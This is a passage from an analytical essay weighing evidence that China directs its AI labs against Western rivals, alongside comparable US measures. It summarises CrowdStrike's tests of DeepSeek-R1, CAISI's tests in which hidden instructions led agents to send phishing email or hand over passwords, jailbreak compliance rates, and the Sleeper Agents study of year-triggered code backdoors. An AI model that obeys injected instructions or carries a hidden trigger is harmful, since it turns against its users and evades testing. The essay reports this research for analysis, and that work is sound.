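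Evidence from 2024 points more strongly to a Chinese connection. In May, the security company Proofpoint reported that someone had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. In October, OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had emailed malware to its employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file that would have let them take control of the victim's computer. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes.

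The malware was a version of a tool that other researchers had linked to Chinese-speaking hackers. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted private information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. The evidence suggests an attempted theft by a group that was probably Chinese. A government may have ordered it, or the hackers may have wanted technology to sell.

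In November 2025, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish enough technical detail for outsiders to confirm who was responsible. The term "state-sponsored" also leaves open whether officials ordered the attacks or only supported the group.

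Even if Anthropic is right, the hackers used a lab's product to attack other targets rather than attacking the lab itself. They misused Claude and embarrassed Anthropic, but they needed Claude to keep working, and they would have gained just as much if Anthropic had suffered no harm.

### DeepSeek and insecure code

The closest thing to technical evidence of sabotage is a November 2025 finding by CrowdStrike, an American security company, that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned something politically sensitive in China.

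CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of R1, so filters on DeepSeek's own website could not explain the result. It wrote 50 programming tasks and prepared 121 versions of each, varying details such as who would use the program and where. It ran every version five times, which gave:

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests for each model

It gave the same requests to several Western models for comparison. R1's code had serious flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no sensitive details, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

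CrowdStrike described the increase as up to 50%, which is easy to misread as the share of R1's code that was bad. The rate rose by about eight percentage points to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Each wording produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate has a margin of error of about five points either way. CrowdStrike also tried many wordings, so the worst one probably overstates the effect. There probably is an effect, but its size is uncertain.

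In one test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build an application for a Uyghur community, and the model left out the checks needed to keep strangers from accessing users' data. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning, then declined to give it.

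CrowdStrike said it could not establish the cause, but it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain names as bad to comply with China's chatbot rules, and this training could also have affected the code it writes. In a related effect that researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others too.

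Results that CrowdStrike had shared with The Washington Post two months earlier support this explanation. Flaws appeared in 22.8% of DeepSeek's answers to requests for industrial control systems, and in 42.1% when the request named the militant group Islamic State as the system's operator. Islamic State is not a specifically Chinese target, and its name raised the rate much more than Tibet's did. The model seems to produce more flawed answers for groups it has learned to associate with negative traits, whether or not Beijing is their main opponent.

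The choice of topics also makes sabotage of Western labs very unlikely. Engineers at OpenAI have little reason to mention Tibet or Falun Gong when they ask for code. A saboteur would choose phrases that often appear in a lab's own work, such as the name of a programming library, and would hardly make the model refuse requests, since refusals draw attention. DeepSeek would have had the same reason to train R1 to follow the Party's line even if bad code could not harm OpenAI.

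It is harder to rule out a plan to harm Tibetans and Uyghurs, whom the Chinese security services do target. But a small rise in the rate of mistakes would be an unreliable way to harm them, since most of the code for Tibet still had no serious flaws. To settle the question, we would need to see DeepSeek's training data, or train a similar model with and without the political material.

CrowdStrike sells products that protect companies from this sort of risk, so it benefits when they worry about AI-written code, and its numbers need an independent check. The same incentive makes its doubts about a planted flaw more credible, because reporting a deliberate Chinese trap would have promoted its products much more effectively.

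### What the American government's tests found

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests comparing three DeepSeek models, including an updated R1, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests covered how easily an outsider could turn a model against its user or get it to help with a crime, as well as the model's abilities and its answers to political questions.

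CAISI gave the models tasks as agents and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average twelve times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulations, some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

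These weaknesses are serious, and a company that connected R1 to its email would be taking a risk. But they are what we would expect from a lab that spent much more on making the model capable than on making it safe. A government planning sabotage would want a weakness that only its own people knew how to use, whereas anyone can exploit these, including an American spy who wants to hijack an agent at a Chinese company.

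CAISI's political results give more evidence of a state role. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party claims four times as often as the American models did. DeepSeek probably trained its models to satisfy China's chatbot rules, and some of that training carried over into the weights it published. This exposes foreign users to Chinese propaganda, which is a form of influence. It does no obvious damage to OpenAI, and may even help it, because some customers will avoid a censored model.

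CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His stake in the result would matter more if the models were closed, but other researchers can download them and repeat much of the work.

None of these tests can exclude a well-hidden backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never changed the year from 2023 would have considered the model safe. Publishing a model's weights helps because thousands of people can examine it, but they still have to guess the trigger or find some trace of it inside the model.

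### Did DeepSeek's owner bet against Nvidia?

After the stock market fell on 27 January 2025, the investor Bill Ackman asked on X whether High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and an affiliate of DeepSeek, had made a fortune by betting on the fall. Traders can make such a bet by short-selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price, or by buying put options, which gain value when a share price falls.

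Ackman asked a question and offered no record of a trade. High-Flyer had the expertise and knew when R1 was coming. But the market took a week to react, and Nvidia's shares were higher three days after the release than before it. Someone who had bought short-dated options to profit from the launch might have lost money before the shares fell.

The rumour is hard to disprove. In January 2025, American rules required large investment managers to report many of the shares and put options they held, but did not require them to publish their short sales. A fund could also have traded through a bank abroad. Regulators can demand brokers' records, so they are much better placed than the public to check it.

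If High-Flyer did bet against Nvidia, the trade would be an ugly and possibly illegal way to make money, but it would not be sabotage as defined here, and it would not implicate the Party-state. High-Flyer would have intended to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, but a lower share price doesn't stop Nvidia from making chips or OpenAI from training models. R1 was also a real product that worked, whereas a typical market manipulator spreads a false story. DeepSeek released strong open models both before and after R1, which suggests that it did not need a bet on Nvidia to justify the release.

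### Influence operations

Graphika, a company that analyses social media, told Reuters in January 2025 that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had spread news of DeepSeek's R1 model in the days before the market fell. The posts, which appeared on Chinese platforms and on X, Facebook and Instagram, presented R1 as a challenge to American dominance.

These posts are the clearest state involvement in the January events, because diplomats and state media are part of the Party-state. They are also rather ordinary, since embassies often boast about their country's successes, and Chinese ones would have boasted about R1 even if Nvidia's shares had risen. Many of the accounts used their owners' real names. Graphika's findings show that officials quickly exploited the release, but not that they had arranged it or that their posts moved the market.

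A covert campaign would look more like one that the security company Mandiant described in 2022. Mandiant found fake accounts posing as Texans who opposed a rare-earths plant proposed by the Australian company Lynas. The accounts complained about pollution and called for protests, and the same network targeted two other Western rare-earths companies. Mandiant called the network pro-Chinese but did not establish who ran it. China dominates the rare-earths industry, so the campaign appears to have been meant to hold back its competitors. It would have had little point unless it could delay or stop the plant.

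A foreign operator could use the same method against an American AI data centre. Many Americans already object to data centres because they use so much electricity and water, and the operator could repeat complaints that real neighbours had made, so the complaints are poor evidence of Chinese involvement. Investigators have to look for signs such as accounts that share a payment method or follow the same posting schedule, and the platforms hold most of that information. A small campaign could easily escape notice, but one large enough to stop construction would have to reach many people, which would give researchers a better chance of finding it.

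### Destructive attacks

The American accusations of unauthorised distillation do not include any claim that Chinese companies wrecked the labs' computers or data.

Whether the public would learn of an attack depends on what it damaged. Millions of customers would notice if ChatGPT stopped working for a day, though OpenAI might not know or reveal the cause. An attacker who corrupted some training data would be much harder to catch, because the lab might see only a disappointing model and blame its own engineers. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, as OpenAI did in 2023.

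The American government and several allies say the Chinese state has prepared for sabotage elsewhere in America. In February 2024 their agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of state-sponsored hackers, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Partly because the targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Beijing denies involvement.

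This passes the counterfactual test much better than anything connected with DeepSeek. Secret access to a water system's controls is of little use to a government unless it wants the option of causing harm. The attribution is also relatively strong, since several governments support it, although much of their evidence is secret. An attack on the power grid could shut down an AI data centre, but it would shut down hospitals and factories too. The alleged target is the United States in wartime, and nothing in the agencies' account suggests a plan against Western labs in particular.

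### The allegations compared

| Allegation | Actor named | Evidence | Step on the scale | Theft, influence or sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing Google's chip secrets, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding | Theft convictions upheld; acquittal on economic espionage under appeal | None shown | Theft |
| Break-in at OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Unidentified hacker | New York Times report; OpenAI believed he had no state ties | None shown | Theft |
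| Malware sent to OpenAI staff, 2024 | SweetSpecter | OpenAI suspected a group based in China; Proofpoint was unsure of a state objective | None shown | Attempted theft |
| Using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic's judgment, with few details published | Encourages or higher, if Anthropic is right | Mainly theft, through a lab's product |
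| Insecure code on sensitive topics | DeepSeek | CrowdStrike's tests; it thinks a planted flaw unlikely | Orders content rules, but not shown to have ordered the flaws | Probably none; a side effect of training |
| Models that are easy to hijack | DeepSeek | CAISI's tests | None shown | None; weak security |
| Models that repeat Party claims | DeepSeek | CAISI's tests | Orders content rules for chatbots in China | Influence |
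| Betting against Nvidia, January 2025 | High-Flyer | Ackman's question, without trading records | None shown | None; speculation, if it happened |
| Promoting R1, January 2025 | Chinese diplomats and state media | Graphika's analysis of their accounts | Carries out | Influence |
| Hidden access to American infrastructure | Volt Typhoon | Joint finding by several governments | Orders or carries out, if they are right | Preparation for sabotage, but not aimed at labs |

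## Would the same tests find state direction in the United States?

Yes, American officials have given direct orders to chip makers and to at least one leading lab, and they openly say they want the chip controls to hold China back. Much of the rest of American AI policy resembles China's. The two countries differ more in how far a company can resist the government.

The table applies the same scale of state responsibility to the main American measures.

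| American measure | Step on the scale | Does it slow a rival or strengthen the home industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Orders or carries out | Mostly slows the rival |
| Ban on investment in Chinese AI | Orders | Slows the rival |
| Limits on federal use of Chinese models | Carries out in some agencies; wider limits are only proposals | Protects the government, and helps American suppliers |
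| Stake in Intel | Encourages, with one condition | Strengthens the home industry |
| Possible stakes in AI labs | None yet | Would share the industry's profits with the public |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Orders | Neither; it held back an American lab |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Coordinates | Neither; it concerns safety |
| Advice to alter answers to copiers | Encourages | Slows the rival, in defence |

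### Chip controls

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced rules "designed to further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips that could go into weapons and military AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Washington also intends to limit Chinese access to related computing and AI applications.

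A cheap model can win customers even if it does no damage to rivals, but an export control is useful only if it holds back its target. If DeepSeek could replace every blocked chip the next day, Washington would have given up Nvidia's sales and gained nothing. The United States therefore intends the harm to Chinese AI, at least as a means to a military end. The controls still aren't sabotage, because the government publishes them.

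Officials don't always cite the military reason. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, said in January 2025 that the United States led the world in AI and that it was "critical that we keep it that way", according to Fortune (2025). That May, under her successor, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The legal argument was that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology, but a warning that deters customers from buying them also protects Nvidia's market.

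The rule of 16 November 2026 deals with chips that Chinese companies rent. These companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an American think tank's estimate that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Voice of America's Ukrainian service puts that at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used about 1,800 older ones just to serve its customers in early 2025, so any serious lab will exceed the limit.

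Two exemptions help show what the government wants. The rule exempts computing for recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see. These systems are a large part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's business, so the rule seems aimed at the training of AI models more than at Chinese technology companies in general. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying shipments to American-owned companies there, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

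Washington has not cut China off completely. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will consider licences for the foreign data centres case by case. In January 2026 they set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China itself. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States, and must not take supply away from American buyers (Federal Register, 2026). A government that only wanted to deny Chinese labs chips would not have allowed that many sales. These conditions put American customers first and still let Nvidia earn money from selling to China.

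### Investment and government purchases

Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that train the largest AI models or build AI for military use or mass surveillance. The government reasons that American investors bring contacts, advice and credibility as well as money. The ban is meant to slow a rival and does little to help American labs directly.

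Beijing reportedly restricts the same investments by requiring Chinese labs to get clearance before accepting American capital. If that capital is as useful to the labs as the Treasury believes, Beijing's requirement helps Washington keep it from them.

Limits on federal use of Chinese models are easier to defend. NASA and the Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek in early 2025, and both would have had reason to protect their data even if doing so did not hurt DeepSeek. Congress is considering much broader limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would also stop agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. A section in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models substantially derived from those of ten Chinese developers. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October 2026.

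The broader limits would affect even an American company that runs Qwen on its own servers, where the worry is a hidden flaw rather than data loss. The proposals would also steer federal money towards American models, but private companies remain free to choose Chinese ones. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to take that choice away, according to Chen and Li.

### Shares in Intel and perhaps in the labs

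In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, the chip maker. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) puts the price at $11.1 billion, and Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* puts it at nearly $9 billion. The larger figure includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

The US government's stake in Intel is passive and brings no board seat, but the government can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. This gives Intel a strong incentive to keep the business, but it falls short of state direction because Intel's managers can still sell. It is also a familiar kind of industrial strategy, since the government wants advanced chip factories in the United States.

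The talks about AI labs are much less definite. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested in 2025 that the company give the government some of its shares, and that the proceeds could go into a fund for the public. President Trump confirmed the discussions in June 2026 and said the public could become "a partner", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. Anthropic was reportedly not involved. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the OpenAI stake under discussion at 5%.

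Chinese state investors hold about the same share of DeepSeek. Their stake does not show that DeepSeek intends to harm OpenAI, just as a US government stake in OpenAI would not show that OpenAI set its prices to hurt DeepSeek.

### An order and an accord

The most direct command to a lab came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that he gave no reason. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, which it did that night. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak that unlocked the models' hacking abilities,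 and called the order disproportionate.

The restriction was temporary, but it was still state direction. Beijing is not known to have ordered any leading Chinese lab to withdraw a model from customers. If it had, American politicians would surely have cited the order as proof that the Party runs the labs. The restriction on Anthropic shows that the government can control a lab's decision when it wants to, but it isn't evidence about who makes the company's other decisions.

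The US government usually asks more gently. An executive order in June encouraged labs to let the government and some infrastructure operators use new models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration didn't publish its full framework for reviewing the models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for it to do so. Outsiders therefore also have an incomplete view of what American officials ask of labs.

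On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the safeguards, hire an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and that the government will not appoint the auditors.

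This meets the definition of coordination because several rivals have agreed to act on a shared plan with the government's help. The plan is about safety and contains nothing about prices or Chinese competitors. A similar meeting in Beijing would likewise be evidence of coordination only on what the companies agreed to there.

### The advice to degrade answers

The American policy closest to sabotage is advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The agencies had a practical reason for keeping the change secret, since a copier who doesn't notice it will keep collecting bad answers. If a lab blocks a copier's route instead, the copier automatically switches to another, according to The Next Web.

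The act is covert, so it has to be judged by its purpose. A lab defending itself should be satisfied if the copier ends up no better off than if it had never asked the questions, while a saboteur would want to leave it worse off than that. Slightly vague or incomplete answers can serve the defensive purpose, since they make the copying a waste of money without damaging anything the copier already had.

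In a harsher version, which would be sabotage, a lab would give suspected copiers code with hidden security holes. A Chinese model trained on that code might then write insecure code for a factory or hospital that had nothing to do with the copying, and it might also get worse at skills its developers had built honestly. "Subtly alter" could cover either version, so the agencies should have said which they meant. If a Chinese ministry gave DeepSeek the same advice about American customers, few people in Washington would assume it meant the milder version.

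The agencies encouraged this tactic, but there is no public evidence that a lab has adopted it. The defences that Anthropic described in October mostly involve blocking. Zhou reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, cut the quotas of suspected copiers and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says these and other measures reduced the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that its detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million honest customers could come under suspicion, though those whose accounts are blocked would know to complain.

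### What remains different

American companies can fight the government in court. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. An appeals court refused to pause the designation, but another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. Even a Chinese company, Xiaomi, persuaded an American judge in 2021 to suspend a Pentagon order that would have barred Americans from investing in it.

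The protection is weaker for export controls because American law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic obeyed the June order and negotiated. China's Foreign Investment Law goes further by making security-review decisions final, so Meta had no real prospect of overturning the Manus order in court.

The United States can also compel secret cooperation. The FBI can demand certain customer records from communications companies without a judge's approval and forbid them to reveal the demand. In 2007 Yahoo resisted an order for foreign users' communications, but it lost in a secret court after the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. These powers are narrower than China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation to help with intelligence work. Companies can also challenge them before judges who don't answer to a ruling party, though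 they may still lose, as Yahoo did.

The United States has no equivalent of the Party committee inside a private company. The nearest parallel is a looser and more visible arrangement from June 2025, when the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels so that they could advise it on technology. Critics of China would find it very significant if a DeepSeek executive held such a rank in the Chinese army. But the American executives serve as individuals, and their appointments don't give the Army an organisation inside each company meant to carry out its policies.

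The federal government also has a far smaller share of private-equity capital than the Chinese state, whose share exceeds 90%, so an American founder whom officials dislike can still raise money elsewhere. A look-through ownership test would still find public bodies behind American labs. California's pension fund for public employees owns shares in Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. An Abu Dhabi state-backed fund co-led OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, but few people conclude from this that Abu Dhabi runs OpenAI.

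These differences give critics a good reason to call the whole comparison misleading. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and a Chinese lab could hardly refuse the People's Liberation Army in the same way. A "voluntary" accord might be compulsory in China, so two governments could rank the same on the scale but have very different power over their companies.

The objection is right about power, and it should affect how we interpret an ambiguous request. A polite request from the NDRC is more likely to be an order than one from the Commerce Department. But we first need evidence that a request was made, and the existence of institutions that apply to every Chinese company isn't evidence of that. American requests can also be hard to refuse. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing, and Nvidia signed the September accord while depending on the US government for its export licences.

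The United States also uses national plans, government shareholdings and controls on technology, so these are poor evidence of a specifically Chinese campaign. Party committees, political rules for chatbots and travel approval for private-sector engineers are much more distinctive. They show how tightly the Party can control companies at home, but not that it plans to damage OpenAI.

### China's accusation of containment

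Beijing makes a similar accusation against Washington. After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its laws in other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

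Much of the evidence of state direction is American. The 2024 chip rules state the aim of impairing Chinese production, and no comparable Chinese document states an aim of impairing American labs. The new rule also governs data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", which Chen and Li quote as a sign of American anxiety. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the government calls winning that race an economic imperative as well as a matter of national security. The Commerce Department announced that it had written the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is better evidence of central direction than anyone has found for DeepSeek's prices.

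The claim of a coordinated campaign is weaker because the departments involved were in conflict. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over which Nvidia's Jensen Huang had just lost his job.

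Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, made much the same point in the Party's own press. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he called the rule hasty and blamed domestic politics and "departmental power struggles". He still considered it containment, and he has a point, since the American departments disagreed more about timing and enforcement than about whether to hold China back. American companies are less united. Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips in China, while Anthropic supports export controls, even though it temporarily lost two of its own models because of one.

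China requested WTO consultations over the chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. China could give the same answer if anyone challenged the Manus order there.

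## What can commercial incentives tell us about intent?

A commercial incentive can explain why a company cut a price or released a model, but it cannot show whether a government also wanted the result. People on both sides of the argument over Chinese AI forget this when they conclude that Beijing must have intended the damage to Western labs because it benefits, or that it had no such purpose because the Chinese company was only trying to make money.

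### From harm to intent

The case for hostile intent usually runs like this:

- Cheap models, free releases and copying harm Western labs.
- The Chinese state gains from the harm.
- The state can command the companies that cause it.
- Therefore the state intends the harm.

The harm to Western labs is real but easy to overstate. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% as Chinese models gained ground, but it was also competing with Anthropic and Google, and nobody has separated the causes. Even an exact measure of the loss would not show that the Chinese state intended it. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that leaders who suffer from another state's action tend to believe it was meant to hurt them.

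The claim that China gains omits the drawbacks. Chinese companies may win customers from a weakened OpenAI, but free releases also give away technology that Beijing is trying to keep at home, and copying has brought threats of American sanctions. Even a clear gain would prove little, because governments gain from many things they did not cause. For example, Anthropic's Chinese rivals presumably benefited when it switched off two of its best models in June 2026 on Washington's orders.

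The state can also command DeepSeek, but it has the same power over every Chinese company. If that power were enough to make DeepSeek's price cut an act of state, ByteDance's decision to double the price of Doubao would be one too.

The argument therefore still needs evidence that officials used their power in this case, and that they did so because of the harm. Similarly, Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, which hurts Chinese developers and suits the US government, and the government has shown that it can give Anthropic orders, but these facts don't show that the government wrote the policy.

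The argument establishes that the Chinese government has a motive and the means to direct its AI companies. Those are good reasons to investigate, and they make state direction more plausible than it would be for a government without them, but they can't show whether it happened.

### Why a profit motive does not clear the state

In the naval wars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels and keep much of the proceeds. The owners of these privateers wanted money, and the governments wanted to ruin the enemy's trade. The owners' accounts would have shown a profitable business but no sign of that strategy.

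*Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (Norris, 2010), the dissertation behind the 2016 book *Chinese Economic Statecraft*, starts from the fact that companies, not governments, carry out most international business. Their dealings can strengthen or weaken a country's security even if nobody planned it. Norris reserves the term economic statecraft for cases in which a state deliberately manipulates such dealings, usually by changing what is profitable for the companies. Two of the effects he describes resemble the accusations about AI. One is "corrosion", the weakening of another country's whole economy, which Scott Galloway expects from cheap Chinese models. The other is "hollowing out", the weakening of the industries that supply another country's military, which Norris says a state might bring about by dumping or subsidies, among other means.

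He names five conditions that determine whether a state can control the companies it wants to use.

| Condition | When the state has more control | The leading Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The companies want what the state wants | They agree on spreading AI, but not on American capital, foreign chips or travel |
| Number of companies | A few, roughly two to six | Nine leading companies, out of 5,100 AI firms by a count that Lin cites |
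| Unity of the state | Officials agree with one another | Ministries have different tasks, and provinces compete |
| Reporting relationship | The state owns, manages or finances the company | Founders control several of the start-ups, but state money is growing |
| Resources | The state has more money and expertise than the company | True for a start-up, less so for Tencent or ByteDance |

On these conditions, Beijing has partial control over the labs, and the degree varies with the subject. The theory also has less support for companies like these because the book's case studies concentrate on state-owned enterprises, national oil companies and sovereign wealth funds, according to the LSE Review of Books (2016). Managers of those organizations answer to officials much more directly than Liang Wenfeng does. The Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* cites Norris in warning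 American officials not to assume that the Party intends economic statecraft, that it is good at it, or that Chinese companies are willing participants.

The condition about goals matters most here. Norris observes that a state can easily get a company to do something it wants to do anyway. Officials then don't need to give an order, so investigators will not find one. The known orders to Chinese labs fit this pattern. They concern money, chips and travel, where a lab left alone might well have chosen differently. The absence of orders about prices and free releases is somewhat weaker evidence of official indifference than it first appears, because officials may like the results very much and see no need to interfere.

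If the Chinese state doesn't interfere with the labs, it isn't directing them. At most it is encouraging them, and the accusation of sabotage then has to be about the purpose of that encouragement. The best guide to that purpose is what the state rewards. The known computing subsidies don't depend on where a lab's customers are. A payment for every customer taken from OpenAI would be hard to explain without a wish to hurt OpenAI, even if the lab receiving it cared only about profit.

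### How much should a piece of evidence change our minds?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a precise answer. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or a probability of 20%. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose somebody starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the state directs what a lab does to its Western rivals, and that the only alternative is that the lab acts for commercial reasons. All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. The lab then publishes a strong model free of charge. That would be very likely under state direction, say 0.9, but the lab has good reasons of its own for open releases, so it would also be likely under commerce alone, say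 0.8:

1/4 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.28

Odds of 0.28 to 1 are a probability of 0.28 ÷ 1.28, or about 22%, so the release raises the probability only slightly from 20%. The table compares the release with two other discoveries, each starting again from 20%.

| What we learn | Probability if the state directs | Probability if commerce alone | Likelihood ratio | New probability of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
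| The lab releases models free | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | About 22% |
| Someone leaks an order | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | About 88% |
| Nobody finds an order | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | About 15% |

Evidence helps distinguish between two explanations when it is much more likely under one than the other. The free release is much weaker evidence of state direction than the leaked order, because it is almost as likely under commercial incentives. This is true even though, under state direction, the release has a probability of 0.9 and the leaked order 0.3.

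Commercial incentives affect the probabilities in the column for commerce alone. If releasing a model free made no business sense, we might put the probability of a release in that column at 0.1, and a release would raise the probability of state direction from 20% to 69%. As the business reasons get better, the likelihood ratio falls towards one and the release stops being useful as evidence for or against state direction. Someone who suspected the state before learning of the lab's motive should suspect it about as much afterwards.

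Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent facts, each with the same ratio as the free release, would raise the probability from 20% to about 45%. But the facts people cite about Chinese labs are seldom independent. Low prices, free models and fast growth abroad may all follow from one decision to compete for foreign developers, in which case counting them separately would count the same evidence three times.

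Weak evidence also does little to settle arguments. Someone who starts at 80% instead of 20% moves to about 82% after the free release. Both people can truthfully say that the release supports state direction, but they still disagree about as much as before. A genuine order would move the person who started at 80% to 99% and the one who started at 20% to 88%.

The figure of 0.01 for a leaked order allows for forgeries and mistakes, but it may be too low. Early reports that regulators had "told" ByteDance to restrict share sales overstated what had happened. If a false or misread order were five times as likely, the leak would raise the probability to only 60%. Investigators would therefore learn much more from checking one document carefully than from collecting another fifty examples of cheap models.

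#### What silence is worth

An order can exist without leaking, and the table uses a 70% chance that it would stay secret. On that assumption, finding no leak lowers the probability that an order exists from 20% to 15%. For a small intelligence request with a 2% chance of leaking, finding no leak would leave the probability almost unchanged. For a price campaign across several labs with an 80% chance of leaking, it would lower the probability to about 5%.

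Finding no leaked order can't raise the probability of state direction under any of these assumptions. A commercial lab has no order to leak, so finding none is at least as likely without direction as with it. With the same numbers, the investigator starts with a 6.8% chance of finding an order and moving to 88%, and a 93.2% chance of finding nothing and moving to 15%. These average out to the original 20%. If a leaked order would be strong evidence of direction, its absence must be at least slight evidence against it, and can't be used as proof of how well Beijing keeps secrets.

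The two-way choice is a simplification, since a state can also encourage a lab without directing it. The starting odds are also a matter of judgment, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine them.

### The Japanese television case

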